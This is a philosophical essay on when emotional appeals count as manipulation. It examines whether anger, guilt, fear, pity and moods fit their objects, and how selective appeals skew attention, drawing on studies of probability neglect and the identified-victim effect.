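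There may be a simpler answer for grief. Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar argue in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object* (2023) that grief is mainly about a loss of possibilities in life, which people come to understand only over a long period. If so, a bereaved person is still taking in the loss months later, and we shouldn't expect their grief to stay the same throughout. This doesn't easily apply to anger, since a victim can often grasp the whole wrong on the day it happens.

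Anger also differs because the offender can do something about it. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that anger responds to the betrayal of a relationship that both people valued, and that sincere contrition lets them value it together again. Na'aman builds on this in *The fitting resolution of anger* (2020), treating anger as one stage in a process of moral repair that may also include an apology and forgiveness. The paper argues more generally that anger can fittingly fade when it belongs to a process that is itself a fitting response to the wrong.

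Suppose Jones's former business partner defrauded him ten years ago. Jones's anger was at 7, which the fraud merited, and has since faded to 1. Smith, who is now competing with the former partner for a contract, retells the story vividly to bring Jones's anger back to 7. If reasons for anger never expire, the revived anger fits, and Smith has merely made Jones see the fraud clearly again. Smith's appeal also seems legitimate if Fritz (2025), in *A Permissive View of Fitting Emotional Change*, is right that both diminished and resurgent emotions can fit an object that hasn't changed. The fraud would then merit anger anywhere in a wide range, perhaps from 1 to 7.

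On Na'aman's view, how much anger fits now depends on what has happened since the fraud. If Jones was angry for years, the partner apologised and Jones forgave him, anger of 7 is probably now too much, and Smith manipulates Jones if he also thinks it is too much. If the partner never admitted anything, the repair is unfinished and the revived anger is more likely to fit. If Jones learns of the fraud only today, anger of 7 may fit just as it would have ten years ago, much as grief fits for the person who gets the late letter.

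Na'aman's view is the closest of these to how people ordinarily judge such cases, since they distinguish reopening a settled quarrel from raising one that nobody settled. But it may permit more appeals to old wrongs than it first appears to. A politician who describes a wrong done to the audience's grandparents may be speaking to people who have never been angry about it. Their anger hasn't had time to consume itself, so if the wrong merits anger from descendants at all, its age is a weak objection to the speech. A critic would have to ask whether anyone has made amends.

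### Guilt trips and soothing talk

A guilt trip, in the usual disapproving sense, is an attempt to make someone feel guiltier than they should. Suppose a man misses Sunday lunch with his mother without phoning, which merits guilt of about 2. She sighs that she will have to get used to eating alone, hoping to raise his guilt to 8 so that he cancels his holiday to stay with her. He did let her down, so some guilt is fitting, and she may have told him nothing false. The excess may lie mainly in what he feels driven to do. On Mason's account, guilt can be disproportionate because the amends it prompts are excessive, so he might feel only slightly guilty and still be wrong to think he owes it to her to cancel the holiday.

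Making someone feel guilty is not always a guilt trip in this sense. Suppose he has forgotten her birthday three years running and feels no guilt. If she tells him how much it hurt in order to raise his guilt from 0 to 4, she is only reproaching him.

The test is less convincing if the mother sincerely believes that missing one lunch merits guilt of 8. Noggle says that people who sulk because they sincerely think they are entitled to more attention, as many children do, may be selfish but are not manipulating anyone. By that reasoning, the mother would not be manipulating her son, though he would probably call it a guilt trip whether or not she was sincere.

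A person can also try to make someone's emotion weaker than is fitting. Suppose Jones's manager has deliberately underpaid him for a year, which merits anger of 7. The manager takes him out for coffee, jokes with him and says that everybody is under pressure, until Jones's anger falls to 2. If the manager knows that 7 is right, he is trying to produce an unfitting emotion, just as in the guilt trip, though this is easier to miss because Jones ends up calm. It would be different if a software fault had caused the underpayment and the manager explained this to him. The explanation would reduce the anger that the underpayment merits, and Jones's anger would fall because he understood the situation better.

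If the manager removes Jones's anger altogether, critics can't object that the anger is too weak, because there is none. They have to say that Jones ought to be angry, just as critics of the accomplice who joked a man out of his guilt have to say that the man ought to feel guilty.

But that seems to condemn ordinary kindness. Suppose a friend takes Jones to a football match to take his mind off his pay for an evening. The friend also wants Jones to feel less anger than the underpayment merits. The best defence of the friend probably relies on the difference between an episode of an emotion and a disposition to have such episodes. After the match, Jones will be as disposed to get angry about his pay as he was before, whereas the manager hopes he will stop minding for good. Mason's account covers only episodes, so this defence would require extending the proportionality condition to dispositions.

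Compassion can also dampen anger. *Fitting Diminishment of Anger* argues that anger can fittingly give way to compassion even if the offender never apologises. Its example is a neighbour who, asked to turn down loud music, screams expletives and slams the door. Anger fits the neighbour's behaviour, and compassion fits what the behaviour reveals about the neighbour's life, which probably includes feeling powerless to protect something they value. If the paper is right, a manager who truthfully tells Jones how frightened he was of losing his own job may cool Jones's anger without making Jones feel anything unfitting, even if he tells the story only to avoid a complaint. If the manager invents the story, Jones's compassion has no basis in what happened, and the manager is manipulating him.

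## Whether feelings track the probability and size of a harm

Jones was angry about something that had already happened. Fear is mostly about things that may never happen, so its proper strength seems to depend partly on how likely they are. A worse harm clearly merits more fear, but it is less clear how much the fear should decrease when the same harm is less likely.

### Two rules for merited fear

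Suppose one drug permanently blinds 1 patient in 100 and another blinds 1 in 10,000. Under one rule, a patient's fear should be proportional to expected harm, the badness of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The first drug is a hundred times as likely to blind the patient, so it merits a hundred times as much fear. Under a rival rule, fear should depend mainly on how bad the outcome would be, as long as it is a real possibility. Blindness is equally bad in both cases, so the two drugs merit about the same fear.

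The table applies these rules on a scale from 0 to 10, assuming that near-certain blindness merits a fear of 10. It also includes an invented compromise, in which each tenfold drop in probability lowers the merited fear by 2 points.

| Rule | Fear merited at 1 in 100 | Fear merited at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to expected harm | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Mainly how bad the outcome is | Nearly 10 | Nearly 10 |
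| Compromise | 6 | 2 |

Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000, and a rival company describes going blind so vividly that patients' fear rises to 6. Under the expected-harm rule and the compromise, the company has aroused far too much fear, but under the badness rule the patients still aren't afraid enough.

The argument for taking probability into account starts from the common assumption, set out in Blatter's *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (2025), that danger consists in a probability of harm to something of value. If so, thin ice is more dangerous than thick ice and merits more fear, even though falling through either would be equally deadly. More fear seems fitting on thin ice even for a passenger strapped into a sledge, who can't choose anything, so the claim isn't just about rational choice.

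However, this argument shows only that fear should rise with probability. Multiplying probability by badness comes from theories of choice, where it helps people weigh risks against costs, and it isn't obvious why the same arithmetic should apply to a feeling. Strict proportionality also implies that a patient with a 1 in 100 risk of blindness should feel only a hundredth of the fear that near-certain blindness merits. The patient would hardly notice so little fear, and we would probably think the patient hadn't taken in the risk.

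The badness rule is attractive because people fear outcomes. The patient fears going blind, which would be just as bad however unlikely it was beforehand. Probability might then matter only as a threshold that a harm must pass to merit fear. Noggle's rough rule, which requires the feared outcome to be at least probable, sets this threshold much too high. The patient will probably keep their sight in both versions, so neither risk would merit any fear under that rule.

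Lowering the threshold causes a different problem. Fritz argues in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* that so many possible outcomes are bad and uncertain that fitting anxiety almost inevitably conflicts with prudence. The badness rule makes this conflict extreme, because intense fear of falling trees and burst blood vessels would be fitting all day, and the only reasons against it, such as wanting to enjoy life, would be of the wrong kind. A persuader could also terrify people about almost anything and pass the fittingness test.

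Terrorism is a harder case. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, measures fear against expected harm and says that terrorists can produce public fear that greatly exceeds this "discounted harm". The philosopher Fish replies that people may reasonably fear terrorism even if they know it is unlikely to hurt them, partly because terrorism is not mainly about risk. That may be right, but it doesn't clearly support the badness rule, because if terrorism also threatens things like public trust, the expected harm is larger than the harm from deaths alone.

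*Fear beyond danger* argues that fear responds to what is unsafe, and that whether something is unsafe depends partly on whether a person can handle the situation. A snake might therefore merit less fear from a trained handler than from a hiker. The expected-harm rule can mostly account for this, since the handler is less likely to get bitten.

Something like the compromise seems most plausible. Fear should increase with both the severity and the probability of a harm, but less steeply than expected harm does. Nothing supports the compromise's exact numbers, though.

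### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, studied how much probability matters when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. For some participants the outcome was losing $20, and for others a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median payments.

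| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

So people would pay 18 times as much to avoid the loss when it was almost certain, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee call outcomes like the shock "affect-rich" and outcomes like the loss "affect-poor". They found a similar pattern with prizes. When either prize was certain, people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, but they preferred a 1% chance of the kiss to a 1% chance of the money.

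These choices were imaginary, and the shock and the loss may not have been equally bad. *Money does not stink* reports an experiment that avoids both problems. The experimenters set each monetary loss at the amount participants would pay to avoid an unpleasant smell, then had them gamble with real smells and real money. The participants were still less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells than with money. This makes the general finding more credible, although a bad smell isn't frightening.

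People's fear of the shock may have been roughly fitting even though their payments were badly mistaken. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay only about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of it. But if an almost certain shock merits a fear of 10, the compromise in the previous table allows a fear of 6 for a 1% chance. If people's fear was in the same ratio as their payments, 7 to 10, their fear of the 1% chance was only slightly excessive.

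Fear is more likely to be excessive when the risk is much smaller. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports an experiment in which people read a vivid description of a cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water. The typical amount they would pay to eliminate the risk was the same whether it was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. If fear also stays the same as a risk becomes this small, it will eventually exceed what the risk merits under any rule that gives probability real weight. But people might have given the same amount because they couldn't tell two such tiny numbers apart, rather than mainly because of their feelings.

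Sunstein calls the general tendency probability neglect. When strong emotions are involved, people focus on how good or bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He claims that probability affects them much less than standard theories of choice predict, not that they ignore it altogether.

### How fear affects choices and beliefs

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) explain why this might happen. They hypothesize that people's feelings when they make a choice often differ from their assessment of the risk, and that when the two differ, the feelings often drive what people do. Feelings respond strongly to mental images, and the image of getting a shock is much the same whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

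This can lead to akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what there is most reason to do. A patient might conclude that the drug is well worth the risk and then be too frightened to swallow it. But not every case that looks like this is akrasia. Sunstein describes people who admit after a crash that the risk of flying is tiny but still refuse to fly, partly because they don't want to spend the flight feeling anxious. Their refusal might be sensible by their own judgement, even if the anxiety is excessive.

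Fear can also change what people believe. Slovic (2002) describes the affect heuristic, in which people judge something by how good or bad they feel about it. People who learn that a technology is riskier also tend to judge it less beneficial, which is one sign of this heuristic. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, replicated this result in two large studies and found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies.

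A company that frightens patients about a rival's drug may therefore also lead them to think the drug works less well, without mentioning its effectiveness. If the company intends this, it is moving both emotion and belief away from their ideals. Checking only whether the fear fits would then miss the effect on belief.

### One hungry girl and millions of hungry people

Pity raises a similar problem, but with the number of victims instead of probability. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey and then gave them a letter inviting donations to Save the Children. One version had a picture of Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Another gave statistics, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food.

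In the first experiment, with 121 people, the average gift was $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. The tendency to give more to a specific person than to unnamed people in similar need is called the identified-victim effect. Telling some participants about this effect before asking for money cut their average gift to Rokia to $1.36 but barely changed the average gift to the statistical victims, which was $1.26.

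Small and colleagues think there is no correct amount to give, so the results can show only that people care inconsistently, not that they pity Rokia too much. A donor might also give less to millions of people because $5 would make so little difference to them. *Helping one or helping many?*, a 2019 meta-analysis, found that perceived impact probably helps explain why the number of victims affects helping.

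The effect on gifts may not be real. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman ran a version of this research with hypothetical donations and found no identified-victim effect. They also reanalysed 41 earlier effects, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated an average correlation of 0.002, practically zero. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a July 2026 working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues that lists the identified-victim effect among the findings that failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The field experiments are important because hypothetical donations can't explain their failure.

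For the fittingness test, though, feelings matter more than gifts. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying a child, for example with a picture and a short story, influenced people's feelings but did not increase what they said they would give. Small and colleagues had found almost the reverse in their first experiment, where Rokia attracted larger gifts but the ratings of feelings didn't differ significantly. I put more weight on the later research because it is much larger, so I think one child's story probably does arouse stronger feelings than a description of many people in need.

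People may pity Rokia more than they pity 11 million hungry people without pitying her too much. The millions can't merit 11 million times as much pity as she does, since nobody could feel that much, but they surely merit more. People more likely feel too little for the millions, and a charity that shows Rokia's picture doesn't make anyone's pity for her unfitting.

### True stories about rare and common dangers

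Feelings respond readily to what people can picture, so a persuader can arouse too much fear without lying. Suppose someone who dislikes Halloween tells parents a true, detailed story about a child who bit into a sweet with a razor blade in it. Such incidents are extremely rare, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, mention children who miss Halloween because of them. If the risk merits a fear level of 1 and the story raises the parents' fear to 6, their fear is excessive even if everything they believe is true, including that such incidents hardly ever happen.

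The same vividness can correct a fear that is too weak. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently. Suppose their risk merits fear of 6 and they feel only 1. A survivor's description of water coming up the stairs might raise their fear to about the right level, while a table of flood frequencies would leave it at 1. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein recommends such reminders for risks that people neglect, but warns that overreaction can also be a serious problem.

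So, as with Smith's words to Jones, an observer can't tell from the vividness of an appeal alone whether it is manipulative.

### Whether stating the odds cures the excess

The shock experiment suggests that stating the probability alongside the story often won't be enough, because the participants knew the exact probability and it barely affected what they would pay. In research on giving, Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, similarly found in three preregistered experiments that one recipient's story raised more money than an argument or a set of numerical results. When they varied the numbers, figures describing a highly effective programme raised about as much as figures describing one that barely helped.

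Telling people how effective their giving is works less well than it sounds, and two meta-analyses by Hornsey, Spence and Chapman (2026), covering 124 papers and 74,797 people, help explain why. People who thought their giving was more effective tended to give more (a correlation of 0.42), but when researchers manipulated effectiveness, its correlation with giving was only 0.03. People may sincerely think that such information matters to them and still not respond to it much.

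One result that seems to support the remedy is weak evidence for it. In another experiment, with 159 people, Small and colleagues found that adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. The statistics showed that the need was greater than one girl's hunger, so they gave people no reason to feel less pity. If numbers dampen feelings simply by making people more analytical, they could also weaken a fear that was already too weak. The failed replication is another reason not to rely on this result.

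Letting people compare cases looks more promising. In their first study, Moche and colleagues asked people to imagine buying Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who first said what they would give to one child then offered an average of $89.92 for all 20, while those who considered only the group offered $47.09. Vuković (2025), summarising research on the fundraising site GoFundMe, reports that requests showing about five or six beneficiaries tend to attract more money when donors compare several requests, but a single beneficiary works better when donors see only one request. Sunstein similarly expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see what they would lose by ignoring it.

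None of this research tested whether a comparison reduces fear to the right level. Still, if a doctor wants patients to fear a 1 in 10,000 risk of blindness only as much as it merits, comparing it with a familiar risk and with the danger of leaving the illness untreated would probably work better than stating the number alone.

Printing the odds also doesn't settle whether a persuader is manipulative. Suppose the rival company includes the 1 in 10,000 figure because the law requires it, but knows patients will be terrified anyway and wants them to be. On Noggle's account, the company is still manipulating them. A journalist who tells the same story with the same figure, and who foresees the excess fear but doesn't want it, may be careless but isn't a manipulator.

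## Arousing some fitting emotions and leaving out others

A company that frightens patients about a rival's drug arouses mainly fear, but many decisions merit several emotions. Suppose Nina is deciding whether to leave her job to care for her father, who has had a stroke. She once promised to look after him and has visited only twice this year, so some guilt fits. Fear fits too, because she would lose most of her income. So does hope about her career, since she will probably be promoted next year if she stays.

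Nina's brother Owen wants her to come home. Whenever he phones, he talks about the promise and never about money. Her manager wants her to stay and talks only about the promotion. Suppose the guilt Owen makes her feel and the hope her manager gives her are each exactly as strong as they should be. If we check the emotions one at a time, neither persuader has done anything wrong. But if Nina listened to only one of them, she would decide with a lopsided view of her situation, and either of them might be counting on that.

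### How emotions direct attention

Noggle explains what goes wrong using de Sousa's idea that emotions guide people's attention and, through it, their conclusions. De Sousa compared this to chairing a committee, where choosing the questions gives the chairman a lot of influence over the answers. Guilt makes Nina ask what she owes her father, while fear would make her ask how she will pay the rent. She might answer the first question well and still decide badly because she never considered the second.

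Noggle's second ideal is that emotions make things salient to the extent that they are relevant. This is separate from the ideal that emotions have fitting strength, partly because attention is more limited. Nina can be disposed to feel guilt, fear and hope at their proper strengths, but while she is thinking about the promise, she mostly isn't thinking about money. Owen can therefore crowd out her fear by keeping her attention on the promise, without saying anything to calm her.

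Whiteley (2022), in *Harmful salience perspectives*, gives an example of skewed attention without false belief. Two newspaper articles contain the same facts about Brexit, including a rise in hate crime and the savings on the EU membership fee, and differ only in which fact is the headline. Readers of the article that leads with hate crime will tend to notice and remember the costs of Brexit better. Whiteley thinks the choice of headline has a manipulative quality, because readers who don't notice the influence can't correct for it.

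Even word order may matter. Whiteley cites an experiment by Susanne Bruckmüller and colleagues in which people were more likely to endorse gender stereotypes after considering how women lead differently from men than after considering how men lead differently from women. The experiment was about stereotypes, so it is only indirect evidence about emotional appeals.

Munton (2021), in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, similarly argues that someone can be prejudiced against a group purely because certain information about it comes to mind too readily, even if all of that information is accurate and well-founded. If that is right, a state of mind can be faulty because of how its beliefs are organized, even when every belief is good. Presumably, a state of mind made up entirely of fitting emotions can be faulty in the same way.

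However, Whiteley's main concern is harm to the person others are attending to. Monika Korra, a runner who was kidnapped and raped, has said she wants people to know her as a runner and not as a rape victim. Pity for her is fitting, but Whiteley argues that it harms her if the rape is what stands out most about her. Noggle's standard, relevance to the target's decision, can give a different result. What happened to Korra is highly relevant to a donor deciding whether to fund a rape crisis centre, so an appeal that dwelt on it might wrong her without manipulating the donor.

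### The sulk and the lay-off

In Noggle's restaurant case, Hansel wants Chinese food and sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose. Many sulks seem to work by arousing too much sympathy, especially if the strength of an emotion includes how far it moves someone to act, as Mason thinks. If Gretel feels sorry enough for Hansel to give up her turn, her sympathy is probably too strong, since missing a Chinese meal merits very little. But she might instead feel only the slight sympathy that his disappointment merits, and give in because his long face keeps his preference in her mind and pushes out her own. Her sympathy would then be the right strength but still misdirect her attention.

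Jack's case is a clearer example, because Jill's anxiety about the lay-offs may be as strong as it should be. Noggle rightly says that Jack's reminder makes something irrelevant to their holiday plans highly salient, but this doesn't quite explain how Jack benefits, since Jill won't treat the lay-offs as a reason to visit his family. Perhaps the fault is one of salience because the worry takes up attention that she would otherwise give to her own wish to see her parents.

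Or perhaps the worry leaves her too worn out to resist. She might give in while still thinking they ought to visit her family, which would be akrasia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's 2025 theory treats all manipulative pressure as working through akrasia. Noggle mentions bullying in the original case, so Jack may well be doing both.

Jack's reminder would be legitimate if the case were slightly different. Suppose Jill's family live abroad and his live an hour away. Her job then affects whether they can afford flights to visit her family, and he might be right to bring it up. He would still be manipulating her if he wanted the worry to count for more than the cost of the tickets warrants.

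### Judging the emotions together

Adding the salience ideal to the fittingness test gives an extended test with two parts. A persuader manipulates someone if, by the persuader's own standards, either of these is true:

1. The persuader tries to make one of the target's emotions fit its object less well.
2. The persuader tries to make the target's emotions, taken together, direct attention less in line with what is relevant to the decision.

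In both parts, the comparison is with what the target would have felt and attended to without the appeal.

The second part can't replace the first. Suppose Nina is thinking about nothing but money, and Owen tells her, falsely, that their father has only days to live. Her alarm might make her attention more balanced, but Owen is still manipulating her, because nothing merits that alarm.

Here is an example of the second part, with invented numbers. Suppose Owen thinks that if Nina spends an hour thinking about her decision, she should give about 30 minutes to her father, 20 to money and 10 to her career. The table shows how he expects the same speech about the promise to affect her in two versions of the story.

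| | Father | Money | Career |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Owen thinks is right | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Nina is balanced, before the speech | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Nina is balanced, after the speech | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Nina is preoccupied with money, before the speech | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Nina is preoccupied with money, after the speech | 25 | 25 | 10 |

If these are the effects Owen wants, he manipulates Nina when her thinking is already balanced but not when she is preoccupied with money. The guilt he arouses is fitting in both versions, and he leaves out the same things, so testing each emotion separately would give the same result for both. Minutes are a crude measure, since people can think about something briefly and still give it a lot of weight. But the example shows that a one-sided appeal can make someone's overall view less one-sided. To apply the extended test, an observer has to know what Owen thought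 was already on Nina's mind.

### Leaving out feelings and leaving out facts

Selecting emotions resembles selecting evidence. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her pro-choice view on abortion. She keeps quiet about some true facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her view, because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Anna gives Bob only true and relevant reasons for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but Breakey argues that she still manipulates him, because she secretly decides for him which facts he can consider.

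Owen seems to do much the same with feelings. If someone can manipulate by selecting which true reasons to give, they can presumably also manipulate by selecting which fitting emotions to arouse.

Some differences between the cases favour Owen, though. Breakey says it isn't plausibly manipulation to leave out evidence that the listener already has, because the listener can bring it up. Nina knows what her rent is, whereas Bob can't bring up facts he has never heard of. But if Nina's knowledge were enough to excuse Owen, Gretel's knowledge of what she wants to eat would excuse Hansel. People can know something without thinking of it when they decide, and a strong feeling can help keep it out of mind. So Owen has this excuse only if he expects Nina to think about the rent without his help. Another difference in his favour is that Nina can wait until the guilt dies down and think again, which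 wouldn't help Bob.

Breakey also doesn't count emphasis as manipulation of this kind. A persuader may put the best points first and dwell on them, but may not bury an awkward fact in the fine print to hide it. By this definition, an editor who only chooses the headline isn't manipulating anyone. Whiteley's view seems more plausible for emotional appeals, because dwelling on something is the normal way to arouse feelings about it. If Owen mentions money once and then spends an hour on the promise, Nina will probably feel almost as if he had never mentioned it.

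Breakey's case also shows a disagreement with Noggle. Noggle agrees that people can manipulate by omission, and gives the example of a charity that doesn't tell donors how much of their money it spends on overheads such as large salaries. But that charity presumably knows the donors would be right to care, whereas Anna thinks her facts would only mislead Bob. By Noggle's standard, she isn't manipulating him, because she is trying to improve his thinking.

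The extended test gives the same result for Owen if he sincerely thinks that money shouldn't affect Nina's decision. Breakey's argument suggests that he would still wrong her by hiding something she would want to consider. He may, but the objection would then be that Nina has a right to weigh the money herself, even if leaving it out would improve her emotions and attention.

### Short appeals and partial advocates

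No appeal can arouse every emotion that a decision merits, and a charity may have only thirty seconds. Under the extended test, an incomplete appeal is manipulative only if the persuader is trying to make the target's attention worse. Someone who describes starving children needn't also arouse fear about the listener's mortgage, since most listeners already have their own bills in mind.

Breakey allows a persuader with little time to cover only the points that seem most telling, but adds that long or repeated conversations will eventually leave room for the rest. Owen phones every week, so lack of time won't excuse his omissions for long.

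A bolder defence is that every appeal skews attention somehow, so nobody can object to skewing it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges (subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices) with an analogy. A man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose just as it closes.

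Advocates are harder to judge. A defence lawyer may arouse only pity for the defendant and leave indignation to the prosecutor. If she wants the jurors to hear both sides and reach a balanced view, she isn't trying to skew their attention overall. But this justification is less convincing if she would be delighted for the prosecutor to give a poor closing speech.

On Breakey's definition, a persuader doesn't manipulate listeners who have a compelling reason to expect omissions, because they can look for the other side elsewhere. This exempts many politicians, salespeople and openly hostile opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a different way to excuse some partial appeals, on which manipulation isn't wrong in some contexts, such as when a play works on its audience's emotions. This second approach fits Noggle's theory better, since the jurors' expectations don't change what the lawyer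 is trying to do to them.

Expecting a one-sided appeal probably also protects people less against feelings than against missing facts. A juror who knows the lawyer is leaving things out can discount her argument. But knowing she wants to arouse pity may not stop the juror from feeling it, just as Gretel may give in to a sulk she recognises as a sulk. An opponent who arouses the missing emotion is likely to help more than a warning.

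Nina does hear from both sides. Owen arouses guilt and her manager arouses hope, but neither has much reason to interest her in a third option, such as working part-time and paying a carer. If de Sousa is right that emotions narrow the options people consider, the two appeals may leave her considering only the two options her persuaders prefer.

Owen also can't easily claim an advocate's freedom to be partial, because Nina probably expects her brother to help her think, even if she may expect her manager to argue for staying. Breakey describes similar ambiguity about roles when someone buys a car from a best friend who is a salesperson, or when a doctor recommends a treatment and must also get the patient's informed consent. Owen could make his role clearer by telling Nina that he desperately wants her to come home and that she should ask someone else about the money.

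### Relevance without a procedure

The extended test depends on what is relevant to a decision, and Noggle admits that there is no procedure for working that out. This matters little in Jack's case, because he knows that the lay-offs have nothing to do with the holidays, but it matters more in Nina's, because nobody can show that her promise deserves exactly 30 minutes of an hour's thought. As with the strength of anger, it is probably better to allow a range. Owen would then fail the second part only if he wanted to move her attention outside the range he thinks reasonable, or further outside it.

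There may also be more than one standard for what should stand out to someone. In *Priority and Prejudice*, Munton (2025) argues that the patterns of salience that best serve knowledge compete with salience's practical purposes. Suppose Nina goes home and her father's condition gets worse. She may understand the situation best if his decline is always vivid to her, but she may be able to care for him only if it isn't. Noggle's ideal concerns the decision or situation at hand, so a friend who keeps her mind on the next meal and bath needn't be manipulating her.

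But people can disagree about what the situation at hand is. In one of Noggle's footnotes, two people at a dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One of them mentions a new scientific finding, knowing that it will set the other, a chemist, off on a long and annoying monologue. The chemist's enthusiasm may be entirely fitting, and he may even be grateful to hear about a finding relevant to his work. Noggle still counts this as manipulation, because the rival is trying to distract him from what matters at the dinner. Owen would be doing something similar if he got Nina to spend the evening thinking about whether she has been a good daughter, when she has to decide who will look after their father for the next two years.

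## Moods induced by tone, music and voice

Everything Owen has said to Nina has been about something, such as the promise or their father. He could also influence her without raising any subject. Suppose he drives her home from the station, plays slow, sad songs and speaks in a low, tired voice, so that she is gloomy before they have discussed anything. If someone asked what she was gloomy about, she might truthfully answer "nothing really". Gloom of this kind is a mood, a lasting feeling that seems to be about nothing in particular. Cohen includes moods among the things manipulators try to influence, but it is hard to see how the fittingness test could apply to them:

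1. A feeling can fit, or fail to fit, only if it has an object.
2. Moods have no object.
3. So moods can neither fit nor fail to fit.
4. So a persuader who changes only a person's mood isn't trying to make them feel anything unfitting.
5. An emotional appeal is manipulative only if the persuader tries to make the target feel something unfitting.
6. So a persuader who changes only a person's mood isn't manipulating them.

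*In Search for the Rationality of Moods* (Hatzimoysis, 2019) suggests that most philosophers of emotion accept something like the first three steps, and that this is why they write so much about whether emotions are rational and so little about moods.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of fit, but a mood might still be accurate in some other way. Hatzimoysis discusses a theory that moods monitor whether people have enough energy for the demands they face. Nina's gloom would then be accurate if she were overstretched. He objects that the theory implies someone who sees nothing worth doing should be in high spirits, since they face no demands and have energy to spare, but such people are more likely to be bored or depressed.

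Premise 5 leaves out salience, which the extended test adds. In *A Little Mood Music*, Kostochka draws on an account that counts patterns of attention as part of a mood, and argues that music can literally have a mood by having a similar structure. If that account is right, Owen's songs change what Nina attends to as soon as they make her gloomy, so the extended test can apply even if her gloom isn't about anything. But most of the dispute is about premise 2.

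### What moods might be about

The table shows what an anxious mood might be on five views, and when it would fit.

| What an anxious mood is | When it fits |
|---|---|
| A readiness to become afraid, with no object of its own | It can neither fit nor fail to fit |
| A feeling about things in general | When things in general are threatening |
| A signal that threats are more likely than usual | When they are more likely than usual |
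| Fear of something the person doesn't know they are afraid of | When that thing is dangerous |
| A feeling about a tense atmosphere | When the place has that atmosphere |

*A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (Sizer, 2000) defends a version of the no-object view, on which moods are biases in processes such as memory and attention. *Moods* (Grzankowski and Textor, 2022) defends another, on which moods are temporary dispositions to have certain emotions. Its example is John, who has drunk a lot of champagne and finds almost everything funny. On this view, his mood disposes him to be amused by nearly anything, but it isn't about any of the things that amuse him. The view explains why an irritable person who complains about dinner, then learns that it is actually very good, soon finds something else to complain about.

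Cassaghi (2024) notes in *I Don't Feel like That* that philosophers who think moods are about something usually say it is something very general, such as the whole world. Uriah Kriegel holds that moods are about things in general, just as "dogs bark" is about dogs in general and is true even though some dogs don't bark. On his view, someone can be upset about a lost wallet and still be in a cheerful mood. Mitchell (2019) argues in *The intentionality and intelligibility of moods* that moods are directed at a person's total environment and that some are appropriate responses to how the world appears.

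The usual objection is that a feeling about everything can still be an emotion. Grzankowski and Textor point out that someone who is furious with all of humanity feels anger and isn't merely in an angry mood. The view also gives strange results when combined with Noggle's theory, which judges persuaders by their own standards. Suppose two café owners play the same cheerful music, but one thinks life is good on the whole and the other thinks it is bleak. If cheerfulness fits only when things in general are good, the pessimist manipulates every customer and the optimist manipulates none. Hardly anyone would think their views about life make this difference.

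The third view gives more useful results. Price (2006), in *Affect without Object*, suggests that irritability and apprehension are states of vigilance, which prepare people for offences or threats that are more likely than usual. Annie, for example, comes home irritable and snaps at her colleague Bill when he phones about a problem at work. Her mood may be correct if she is irritable because her difficult father is about to ring, but it is an illusion if she has just drunk too much coffee. Such a mood can also become inappropriate by lasting too long, since it concerns only the near future.

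On this account, the ordinary fittingness test applies to some moods. For example, a shop that sells burglar alarms might play faint, uneasy music to make customers apprehensive. If the owner knows that the customers are unlikely to face any threat soon, the owner is trying to induce an unfitting mood.

Grzankowski and Textor object that nostalgia can't be a forecast, because it is about the past if it is about anything. That is a good reason not to extend the account to every mood, but Price defends it only for irritability and apprehension. Grzankowski and Textor also describe someone who wakes up in a foul mood after a bad night, with nobody around and nothing that needs doing. It doesn't seem to the person that anything annoying is likely to happen. This is a problem mainly for Christine Tappolet, who holds that a mood is a perceptual experience of what is likely. Price can say that the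 mood is a false alarm, because a signal can be wrong without the person noticing what it indicates.

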